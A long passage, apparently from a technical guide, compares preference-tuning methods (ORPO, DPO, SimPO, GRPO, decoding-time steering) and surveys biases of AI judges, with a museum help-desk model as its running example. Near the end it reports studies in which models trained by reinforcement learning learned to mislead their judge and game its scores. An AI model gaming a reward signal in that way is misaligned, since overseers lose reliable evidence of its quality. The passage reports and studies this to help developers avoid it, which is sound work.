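The margin γ sets a target for the gap between the chosen and rejected replies. ORPO has no such target. Meng and colleagues generally got good results with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen reply reaches the target when it leads by 0.5 per token. Zhao and colleagues interpret γ as a stand-in for the reference model, because using it amounts to assuming that a good reference model would favour the chosen reply by the same amount in every pair.

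Like ORPO, SimPO needs no reference model, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that not having one can make SimPO less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. Meng and colleagues found that their SimPO models stayed fairly close to the starting point anyway, and credited a low learning rate, varied data and the models' resistance to forgetting. The museum's pairs are less varied because they all concern one building, so the museum would have to rely more on a low learning rate.

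### When the chosen reply loses probability

The DPO and SimPO losses depend only on the gap between the two replies' scores, so either loss can fall while both replies become less probable. The table shows this for the café pair, assuming 24 tokens per reply. The settings are β = 0.1 for DPO, β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO, and λ = 0.1 for ORPO.

| | Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | SimPO loss | ORPO loss |
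|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.693 | 1.463 | 0.879 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.137 | 0.513 | 0.525 |
| Both fall | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.137 | 0.513 | 1.033 |

DPO and SimPO give the last two rows the same loss, although the honest reply has become less likely in one of them. ORPO's loss rises in that row because the SFT term grows by 0.2, while the weighted penalty shrinks by only 0.047.

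In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen reply's probability. It matters because the lost probability must go to other replies. In one experiment, they used DPO to train a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

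The model stores a vector for each token. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" moves its internal state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Both words have a negative meaning, so the subtraction removes much of it, and what remains can point toward "Yes".

With whole replies, the risk depends on how similar the two look to the model. Razin and colleagues measure this with a score they call CHES:

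CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − ‖H(chosen)‖²

H is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the reply, and a single forward pass over the data is enough to compute the scores. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the chosen replies' probability fell more in the groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict the falls, so a small revision like the one in the museum's good café pair isn't necessarily a problem.

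Pairs in which both replies mean nearly the same thing carry more risk. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of replies to unsafe requests, marked refusals as better, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. For the museum, using DPO on many pairs of honest replies that differ only in tone might likewise make honest replies in general less likely.

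Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores led to a higher refusal rate than adding the SFT term. ORPO already has an SFT term, but they did not test ORPO.

How well that term protects the chosen reply depends on λ. For the change in the table, ORPO's loss falls instead of rising once λ exceeds about 0.43. This fits Hong and colleagues' run at λ = 1.0, in which both replies lost probability.

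Displacement is also a concern with swapped pairs, in which the same reply is chosen under one system prompt and rejected under another. Razin and colleagues show that displacement gets worse when a chosen reply is also the rejected reply to a different prompt. ORPO's SFT term should help here too, though nobody has tested this on swapped pairs.

### One stage or two

Hong and colleagues presented the single stage as an advantage of ORPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, first released in 2025, challenges that view. Its argument begins by expanding ORPO's penalty:

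L_OR = −log P(chosen) − log(1 − P(rejected)) + log[P(chosen)(1 − P(rejected)) + P(rejected)(1 − P(chosen))]

For the café pair before training, the three terms are 0.8, 0.686 and −0.694, which add up to the penalty of about 0.79. The first term is the SFT loss, so the researchers suspected that ORPO's separate SFT term was redundant and that a model would do better with SFT first and then the penalty alone.

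The expansion supports only part of this. Without the λ multiplier, the penalty pushes the chosen reply up with a strength of 0.99 before training and 0.55 after, while the SFT term's strength stays at 1. The penalty can therefore replace SFT at first, but its push weakens as the two replies separate.

The experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with several methods and tuned the settings for each. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates, with standard errors below one point.

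| Starting point | Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SFT | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base model | ORPO | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT model | ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT model | ORPO's penalty alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO improved to about the level of DPO when the SFT term was removed from its loss after a separate SFT stage. Adding the SFT stage without removing that term didn't help.

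One-stage ORPO may have more potential than the table suggests. Its best λ (1.0) and best learning rate (10⁻⁵) were the highest values the researchers tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. That λ is also ten times the usual default. Both results suggest that at common settings ORPO gives too little weight to the comparison between preferred and rejected responses, at least for general chat.

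The researchers then added a second setting, which multiplies the log odds ratio before the sigmoid:

L_OR = −log σ(β log OR)

This β changes how quickly the penalty fades, while λ, which Hugging Face's trainer also calls beta, scales the whole penalty. In the café pair, the factor δ falls to 40% of its initial value during training with the usual β of 1, but only to 66% with β = 0.5. Tuning β raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate by 3.46 points and a 3B model's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts by 7 points.

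The researchers compared eight losses with β included and SFT done first, this time on a separate set of conversations called UltraChat. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model scored 21.5 with SimPO, 20.9 with ORPO's penalty and 19.0 with DPO. The uncertainty is about two points either way, so the order could be due to chance. On the Reddit summaries, all three won 90% to 92% of comparisons.

The difference was clearer between losses that compare the two replies and losses that independently make one reply more likely and the other less likely. Models trained with the four independent losses scored between 13.5 and 17.3 on Arena-Hard, below models trained with any of the four comparative losses. One of the independent losses, APO-zero, did best on revised pairs in the CLAIR experiments, so the ranking may depend on how the developer builds the pairs.

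The separate SFT stage doesn't need much data. With 5% to 10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, the models reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full dataset. With less than 5%, DPO and a related loss that also uses a reference model did better than ORPO's penalty.

These results weaken the case for one-stage training of a base model. The extra stage requires one more run, but in this test it raised the win rate by more than nine points. A developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model, which has already been through SFT, could go straight to DPO or SimPO.

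There are still reasons to be cautious about dropping the SFT term. The penalty alone falls from 0.793 to 0.325 even when both café replies lose probability, so it does not keep the honest reply likely. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure general chat quality, whereas the museum wants the model to reproduce a particular kind of answer. The study did not test whether any model followed a specification.

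### ORPO on a new topic and on scarce data

The museum will train its model on some questions and then receive different ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how well different methods handle such a change. In one of their three tasks, models learned to summarise informal Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. An AI judge, GPT-5-nano, compared each summary with a human-written one. The table shows how often the judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary after the model was trained only on Reddit data.

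| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| ORPO from the base model | 64.2% | 47.6% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, lost little on the news articles. DPO lost the most but was still far ahead of ORPO on both kinds of text. ORPO after SFT was about as good as SFT alone, which is consistent with the Janus results, and worse than ORPO from the base model, as in the *Blur* study.

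Data from the new topic made more difference than the choice of loss. The researchers had a larger model summarise news articles, marked its summaries as chosen and the original ones as rejected, and trained on those pairs. ORPO then won 82.4% of comparisons on news, and DPO won 78.5%. SFT on the larger model's summaries won 83.4%, so the rejected summaries added nothing measurable. ORPO did about as well with a tenth of the pairs. For the museum, a few hundred questions about school visits would probably improve answers on that topic more than a better loss would.

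ORPO and DPO produced less varied summaries than SFT. On a scale where 0 means that all the summaries of an article mean the same thing, SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46, ORPO 0.32 and DPO 0.24. Models trained on the larger model's summaries with losses that use fixed data scored only 0.07 to 0.08. Low variety matters less for a help desk than for a writing assistant.

On a safety task, ORPO had both the best and some of the worst results. After OLMo-3-7B was trained with SFT on a larger model's safe replies, 95.6% of its replies were safe on a new category of harm. Further training on preference pairs lowered that to 63.1% with DPO, but it stayed above 95% with ORPO. ORPO's SFT term may have prevented the drop, though KTO, which learns from replies labelled individually as good or bad, also kept the replies safe without such a term.

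The base model trained with ORPO on the original human-labelled pairs gave safe replies 42.7% of the time on the new category, less than the untrained model's 48.2%. DPO reached 58.1% and KTO 76.5%. A likely reason for ORPO's poor result is that it learned to imitate the reply annotators had marked as the safer of two, which could still be harmful.

Karouzos and colleagues tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, in English, with one change of topic per task. On a question-answering task, their judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They did not compare the judge's ratings of summaries with people's ratings.

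*From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) reports a better result for ORPO on a much narrower task. The model reads an interview transcript and assigns one of four labels for anxiety and depression. The metric is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. ORPO scored 0.318 at best and DPO 0.247. After Arcan rebalanced the training data across the labels, ORPO reached 0.380 and DPO 0.349. The best SFT run scored 0.340, and BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.352.

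These results are the best of several runs. Across the four runs at its best setting, ORPO averaged 0.329, close to the best SFT average of 0.324. When common labels count for more, BERT scored 0.664 and ORPO 0.597. The data come from 189 interviews, and Arcan derived the labels rather than taking them from clinicians. The paper also lists the same numbers of anxious and depressed cases for the training and test sets, so the two sets may draw on the same interviews.

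The study gives some reason to prefer ORPO to DPO when replies are short labels, and a stronger reason to balance the data. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, one-word replies were enough to cause displacement. This might explain DPO's low scores, but Arcan did not check for displacement. A museum whose data has many questions about the café and few about wheelchair access has a similar imbalance, and should fix it before comparing loss functions.

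### Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores

ORPO, DPO and SimPO learn from pairs that the developer builds beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new replies during training and a judge or reward model keeps scoring them. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question and gives reply i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores,

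where rᵢ is its score. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A further term keeps the model near a reference model.

Suppose the museum's model writes eight replies to the café question, and the judge gives 1 to the two honest ones and 0 to the six that invent hours. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each honest reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each reply that invents hours has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight invent hours, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer who uses ORPO can avoid this problem by having another model write an honest reply.

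GRPO trains on replies from the current model, so the training adapts as the model's mistakes change. Karouzos and colleagues think this is why GRPO coped better with news articles. GRPO also kept more variety than the fixed-data losses when all of them learned from the larger model's summaries (0.25 compared with 0.07 to 0.08).

GRPO's results depend heavily on the scorer. On the safety task, 39.5% of Llama's replies in the new category were safe after GRPO with a reward model trained on the original pairs, compared with 95.6% when the reward model was trained on the larger model's replies. GRPO also carries a greater risk of reward hacking than training on fixed pairs.

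Reinforcement learning suits rules that a program can check exactly, since those scores take little compute and are hard to exploit. For the museum's rule on facts, a judge would have to compare newly generated replies with the visitor sheet at each training step. It would make sense to train on fixed pairs first and switch to reinforcement learning only if the model keeps breaking the rules in new ways.

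### Steering the model as it writes

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its choice of each token. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) does this with two signals. One comes from a small added network, trained on the roughly 65,000 preference pairs from the Janus project, which reads the system prompt separately and scores how well each possible next token fits it. The other, which needs no training, is the difference between the model's scores for a token with the real system prompt and with a neutral one.

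At each step, the method takes the model's ten most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest total:

model's score + 0.05 × network's score + 2 × difference due to the system prompt

Suppose the museum's model has written "The café's hours are" and the next word could be "10" or "not". With the museum's prompt, "10" scores 5.0 and "not" scores 4.2, so the model would normally write "10". With a neutral prompt, the scores are 5.1 and 3.0, so the museum's prompt lowers "10" by 0.1 and raises "not" by 1.2. Doubling these changes and adding them to the scores from the museum's prompt gives 4.8 for "10" and 6.6 for "not". The model therefore writes "not", the start of a statement that it lacks the hours. This calculation leaves out the network's score, which has a small weight.

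Kim and colleagues found that SyRuP raised the average score on the Janus benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, from 3.25 to 3.95 out of 5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 3.91 to 4.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. On IFEval, the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction rose from 31.5% to 41.2% for Qwen and from 65.3% to 71.2% for Llama. In multi-turn conversations where the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, Qwen improved greatly, from 6.5% to 25.0%, but three quarters of its replies still failed.

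Most of the gain for Qwen on the Janus benchmark came from the training-free signal, which scored 3.68 when used alone, compared with 3.43 for the added network. But this signal requires running the model a second time for every token. The full method took 2.18 times as long per token as ordinary generation, while the network alone took 1.04 times as long. Memory use hardly changed.

SyRuP would slow down every reply, whereas ORPO's extra work is done once, during training. But with SyRuP the museum could change a rule and the model would follow the new one immediately. The museum would also need access to the model's token scores, which many hosted services don't provide. Kim and colleagues warn that too strong a signal can make replies less natural or less relevant. They compared SyRuP with prompting and other steering methods, but not with models trained by ORPO or DPO. Their scores also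 aren't comparable with the original Janus scores because they used a different judge.

### Choosing a method

The museum has a model that already follows instructions, a stable set of rules and a few hundred pairs whose chosen replies it would be happy to send to visitors. ORPO is a reasonable first run because the museum mainly wants the model to copy those replies. It should also run DPO on the same pairs and SFT on the chosen replies alone, since ORPO has sometimes added little to SFT. With so little data, each run takes little compute, and the museum can count the invented opening times after each.

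The table below suggests what other developers could try first. Most of the evidence behind it comes from general chat, summaries and safety tests, so it doesn't replace a comparison on a developer's own questions.

| | Situation | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model, time for two stages | SFT, then DPO or SimPO | Much higher chat scores than one-stage ORPO in the *Blur* study |
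| | Base model, time for one run | ORPO | Teaches the model to answer and to prefer the better reply together |
| | Model that already follows instructions | DPO, or ORPO if it should copy the chosen replies closely | SFT is already done, and DPO limits drift from earlier behaviour |
| Memory | No room for a frozen copy | ORPO, SimPO, or DPO with stored reference values | None of these keeps a second model in memory |
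| Data | Good replies only | SFT | There is nothing to compare them with |
| | Chosen replies fit to send, rejected ones typical of the model | ORPO | The SFT term copies good replies and protects their probability |
| | Chosen replies better than the rejected ones but still flawed | DPO, or revise the chosen replies first | ORPO would copy the flaws |
| | Many pairs with nearly the same meaning | ORPO with a low λ, or filter the pairs | DPO can make both replies less likely |
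| | Questions and a reliable scorer, but no pairs | GRPO | It scores new replies as the model changes |
| Specification | Stable, with clear right answers | ORPO or DPO | The cost of training is paid once |
| | Changes often or differs for each customer | Steering, as in SyRuP | It uses the current system prompt without retraining |
| | Open-ended writing that needs variety | GRPO | It kept more variety than fixed-data losses when both learned from a larger model |

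## Judges that prefer fluent text to faithful text

ORPO trains the model to copy the chosen reply, so if the judge prefers the museum's warm reply, with its invented opening hours, to the curt one, the model learns to invent opening hours. A judge can make this mistake for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The judge may score the warm reply higher for accuracy because it is polished. It may favour the reply's length, its layout or wording that is familiar to it. Or it may never have checked the reply against the visitor sheet.

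### When one criterion affects another

When people rate something, a good impression of one quality often raises their scores for others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found signs of it in AI judges in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). They used Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model, and asked each judge for an overall preference and a preference on each of five criteria. Averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the correlation between models' overall scores and their scores on each criterion was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

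These figures don't establish that style decided the overall verdict, since a good overall impression could also have raised the style score. A second experiment gives better evidence about cause. The researchers changed all the top-scoring model's replies in one respect and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every reply | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
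| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Sarcasm lowered the model's score about seven times as much as a wrong fact did. GPT-4o-mini may have missed some of the factual errors, which could partly explain why it penalized them so lightly. That explanation is weaker for the museum's judge because it has the visitor sheet.

More recent work finds the same kind of spillover. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes judges that gave similar scores on every criterion even when a reply was objectively weaker on some. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that larger reasoning models were more prone to this. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies a related problem, in which the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt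 even though the reply stays the same. Adding the tone rule to the museum's judge prompt could therefore change the judge's verdict on the facts.

The size of the halo effect is hard to measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 AI judges on student essays, and at first they seemed to show more of it than the more careful human raters. The judges then scored the same traits that people had scored, and the researchers analysed both sets of scores together. On a measure of how strongly the scores for separate traits move together, the median judge's figure was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. No judge exceeded the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. The human raters' figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the judges, so halo figures from different studies aren't comparable.

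### Length and formatting

A judge can also favour a reply for its formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of replies with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. Two Google models, a Claude model and a Llama model strongly preferred the markdown version, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Easier reading may explain part of the preference but not all of it, because the four judges chose markdown more often than people did. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people.

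In the same tests, the order of the replies had almost no effect, which suggests that newer judges are less sensitive to order than older ones. The museum should still run each comparison in both orders, since one of Yagubyan's small judges favoured the reply shown first.

Judges don't all prefer the same length. In Feuer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini heavily penalised the compressed replies. GLM-5.3-Flash, the judge in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, picked the shorter reply in 68% of the pairs on which its two verdicts agreed. A preference for short replies might suit a museum with a 60-word limit, but it could also lead the judge to prefer "Call 555-0142" to a reply that first admits the hours are missing.

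### Wording the judge finds probable

Some bias may come from how predictable a reply is to the judge. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the negative average log-probability of the tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. In the notation used for ORPO, perplexity is 1/P, with P computed by the judge instead of the model being trained. A reply with P = 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with P = 0.25 has a perplexity of 4.

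Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this as a possible reason why judges favour their own replies. They drew on a public set of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models, and had eight of those models act as judges. For pairs that included the judge's own reply, they defined its bias as

Bias = P(judge agrees with people | people prefer the judge's reply) − P(judge agrees with people | people prefer the other reply)

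GPT-4 had the largest bias toward its own replies. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its reply (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other reply (42.5%), a difference of 52.0 percentage points.

This measure probably overstates the problem, because people sometimes mislabel pairs. If GPT-4's reply was better in 92% of pairs and people mislabelled 5% of pairs at random, they would prefer GPT-4's reply 88% of the time, as they did in the data. A perfect judge would agree with 99.5% of those labels, but with only 62% of the labels that favoured the other reply, since many of them would be errors. The measure would therefore give this judge a bias of 0.37, even though it had no self-preference.

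Wataoka and colleagues measured how often judges and people preferred one reply to another as the difference in perplexity between the two changed. Most of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity text, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of the models, whether the judge had written the reply itself made little difference. Later Llama models showed the same pattern. Self-preference may therefore be largely a preference for familiar text, although the researchers could not test this on GPT-4, which does not provide the necessary probabilities.

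Familiarity explains only part of the preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge model M-Prometheus-14B compared answers written in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge was still more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

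Better-defined criteria don't necessarily remove self-preference. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which judges favoured their own model family under fully objective criteria, marking wrong answers as satisfactory at rates of up to 50%.

This could make replies written by museum staff lose to replies written by a model. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue passages of human writing. A commercial detector flagged 98.5% of the continuations from chat-trained models as AI-written, compared with 9.2% of those from the base models. Chat training evidently gives text a recognisable style, and most AI judges are chat-trained too. That style may therefore be more familiar to them than a curator's plain sentences, though the study did not test judges.

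### Rules the judge does not check

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the most direct test of whether judges prefer fluency to fidelity. It has 419 pairs of replies, only one of which follows the instruction in each pair. The researchers took 100 pairs from existing datasets and edited them until one reply was objectively better. They built the other 319 so that the worse reply would look more attractive. For the largest group, they paired a weaker model's answer to the real instruction with a polished answer to a similar but different one. They kept the pairs that misled judges based on ChatGPT and checked them by hand. Experts agreed on the right answer 94% of the time.

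The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with different judge prompts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge prompt | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better reply | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| The same, with general rules for judging | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| Rules, and reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
| Rules, plus criteria and a sample answer that GPT-4 wrote itself | 96.0% | 82.8% |

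The rules told the judge, among other things, to prioritise whether a reply honestly carries out the instruction. They raised GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs by 7.7 points, so it could recognise some of the violations but had not been prioritising them. This supports telling a judge to decide by the specification. Asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy, perhaps because the reasoning did not have to address the instruction. ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the misleading pairs. For ChatGPT, this was partly because of how the researchers selected the pairs.

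A judge may not apply the criteria in its prompt as written. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) reviews evidence that judges often rely on their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse fluency with relevance. In *Curse of Knowledge*, adding a rubric changed the accuracy of three general-purpose judges by −0.3 to +3.3 points on ordinary samples and lowered it on samples designed to exploit the rubric.

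Current judges are better than those of 2023, but they still make errors of this kind. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on six yes-or-no criteria. GPT 5.6 had a macro-F1 of 87.5 out of 100 at detecting hallucination and 85.7 on correctness, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had 91.0 and 90.6. Unlike LLMBar, this test doesn't isolate polished violations, but its results, together with the 2026 tests on formatting, are reason enough for the museum to check a new judge before using it.

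### Auditing the museum's judge

Suppose the museum does such a check, with invented numbers. Its staff take a sample of pairs and record which reply is more faithful to the rules and, separately, which is more fluent. The judge picks the faithful reply in 96% of pairs where it is also the more fluent one, but in only 71% where it is the less fluent. If 30% of the training pairs are of the second kind, 1,000 pairs would contain these errors:

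| | Pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reply is more fluent | 700 | 28 |
| Faithful reply is less fluent | 300 | 87 |
| Total | 1,000 | 115 |

The judge is right 88.5% of the time. In three quarters of its 115 errors, it favors fluency over fidelity. If the errors were random, it would do so in only about 35 of them.

The damage is concentrated on questions like the one about the café, where the honest reply is the plainer one and the wrong-label rate is 29%. In the worked ORPO pair, a rate of about 9% was enough to stop the loss from pushing directly against the invented reply. With the same starting probabilities and λ = 0.1, a 29% rate gives the invented reply an average push of 0.29 × 1.09 − 0.71 × 0.11, or 0.24 upward. The honest reply gets a stronger upward push of about 0.76, so the model would still come to favour it while also learning to write the invented one.

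Even with correct labels, a model could learn to favour fluent replies, because the faithful reply is the more fluent one in 70% of the pairs. The judge's errors raise the share of pairs in which the chosen reply is more fluent to 75.9%. The museum could stop fluency from predicting the faithful reply by building equal numbers of pairs in which that reply is more fluent and less fluent, but with this judge, the share of wrong labels would then rise to 16.5%. It should therefore improve the judge first, or label the harder pairs by hand.

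Repeating each verdict can help show whether a judge's errors are independent. If single verdicts are right about 71% of the time, a majority of five with independent errors would be right 85% of the time. A majority that is still right only about 71% of the time suggests that the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

The sample needs many pairs in which the faithful reply is less fluent. If the staff check 100 of these and the judge gets 71 right, its true accuracy on such pairs could be between about 62% and 79%. If the other figure is unchanged, between 9% and 14% of training labels would be wrong.

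### When a model learns the judge's preference

Dongwu Qian's experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash showed a judge's preference carrying over into a trained model. After the successful first run on 89 pairs, Qian trained another version on 240 pairs. Its replies were far too short for the prompts, which asked for about 300 characters. The table gives the median reply length.

| Training | Pairs | Median characters |
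|---|---|---|
| None | | 237 |
| DPO | 89 | 151 |
| DPO | 240 | 75 |
| DPO, replies within 30 characters of each other | 90 | 121 |
| DPO with an SFT term, weight 0.3 | 240 | 173 |
| DPO with an SFT term, weight 0.1 | 240 | 156 |

The paper's text gives higher figures for the last three rows (170, 246 and 213), so only the general pattern is reliable. The judge had preferred shorter replies, and DPO taught the model to write even shorter ones. Balancing lengths across the whole dataset didn't help, since DPO compares the two replies within each pair. Matching lengths within pairs helped only partly, according to Qian because colloquial writing tends to be brief.

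Adding an SFT term on the chosen reply largely fixed the length problem. A weight of 0.3 also erased the colloquial style that the training was meant to teach, but a weight of 0.1 preserved it. The model trained with the 0.1 weight won 77% of 24 blind comparisons with the starting model, counting ties as half. In a direct comparison, it did no better than the model trained on 89 pairs.

ORPO already includes an SFT term, so it should resist this kind of collapse better than DPO. The judge passed all 16 qualifying comparisons with known answers before it labelled anything, but these didn't reveal its preference for short replies. A qualifying test needs pairs in which the suspected bias favours the wrong answer. The study used one small model and one judge on short Chinese essays, so other combinations could produce different distortions.

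Reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to exploit its judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. They then trained three chat models with GRPO on about 117,000 instructions, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b score the models' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

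Every judge that didn't reason before scoring gave the trained models scores that rose toward the maximum of 9, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.7 to 60.9, where 100 is complete agreement. But models trained on the scores of a judge with such rubrics still learned to exploit that judge.

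A judge's accuracy on a fixed test therefore says little about how safe it is to train on:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Scores from gpt-oss-120b after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The reasoning judges did not solve the problem, although they seemed to. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 replies from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B judge, and found that the model had consistently learned to mislead the judge instead of answering well. Revising the judge's prompt to counter this did not work. The same replies also did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, where the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

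The reasoning judges' success also depended on their training. When the judges learned only from whether their scores were right, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, models trained on their scores showed the same rise and fall described earlier. Judges that averaged about 980 tokens of reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than those that averaged 43, and models trained on their scores received higher scores from gpt-oss-120b.

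The museum's plan carries less of this risk because ORPO trains on fixed pairs. But each new round of pairs from the latest model gives the model another chance to learn what the judge rewards, so the staff should read a sample of chosen replies in every round. Reading samples would have made it easy to spot RLCF's overviews that touched on every checklist item.

### Reducing the bias

The museum can start by asking for the fidelity and fluency verdicts in separate calls. *Curse of Knowledge* found that judging each dimension independently reduced the spillover between criteria, at extra cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per call as its main setting to avoid halo effects. Listing the criteria separately in a single prompt may not be enough, since Feuer and colleagues' judges gave separate preferences, but style still tracked the overall verdict almost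 perfectly. Even with separate calls, the judge that checks facts sees how polished the reply is, so polish may still influence its verdict.

The fluency verdict is useful mainly for sorting pairs for an audit, and the museum should define fluency in the judge's prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that tested AI judges on the same summarisation benchmark and found that only one kept the benchmark's definition of fluency. That definition covers whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical, so a judge using it could call the curt reply fluent even though it isn't warm.

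Requiring the judge to quote evidence, as Chen and colleagues did, addresses the failure to check a rule. The museum's judge would write "none" beside any claim the visitor sheet doesn't support. Reasoning in general did not help GPT-4 on LLMBar, which suggests that the form of the request matters. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the sheet, but a judge can still quote a real line that doesn't support the claim. If the sheet says the galleries close at 5 pm, the judge could cite that line as support for the café's closing time.

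Fluency doesn't affect a program's result, which is another reason to use programs for rules like the word limit. Programs can also check some facts, but not all. A program could flag any time or price in a reply that does not appear in the sheet. It would catch invented café hours of 9 to 4, but it would miss the garden windows, and it would miss café hours of 10 to 5 if those were the galleries' hours.

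Matching the replies in each pair for length and formatting leaves the judge fewer irrelevant differences to reward. The museum could also remove all markdown before showing replies to the judge, unless a rule concerns formatting. But even when two replies were within 30 characters of each other, Qian's judge picked the shorter one 62% of the time, so the museum should also compare the average length of chosen and rejected replies before training.

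Using judges from several model families can cancel out a preference that only one family has, but not one that they all share. The formatting results suggest that some preferences are shared, since models from three companies had the same strong preference. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge's vote less weight when a reply is unusually predictable to that judge, but they did not test this. Qian's two independent judges were both GLM-5.3-Flash, and two copies of one model add little protection against bias. The misleading replies in Liu and colleagues' experiment worked on two different judges, but OpenAI made both.

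A developer can also train the judge. Zangooei and colleagues started with replies that already had a pass or fail label on some criterion. For each one, they had a model write a counterfactual, a version with the opposite label but as similar as possible in style, length and topic. A second model checked each pair in both orders. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict the original labels and to pick the reply in each pair that met the criterion. The museum's good café pair is an example of such a pair.

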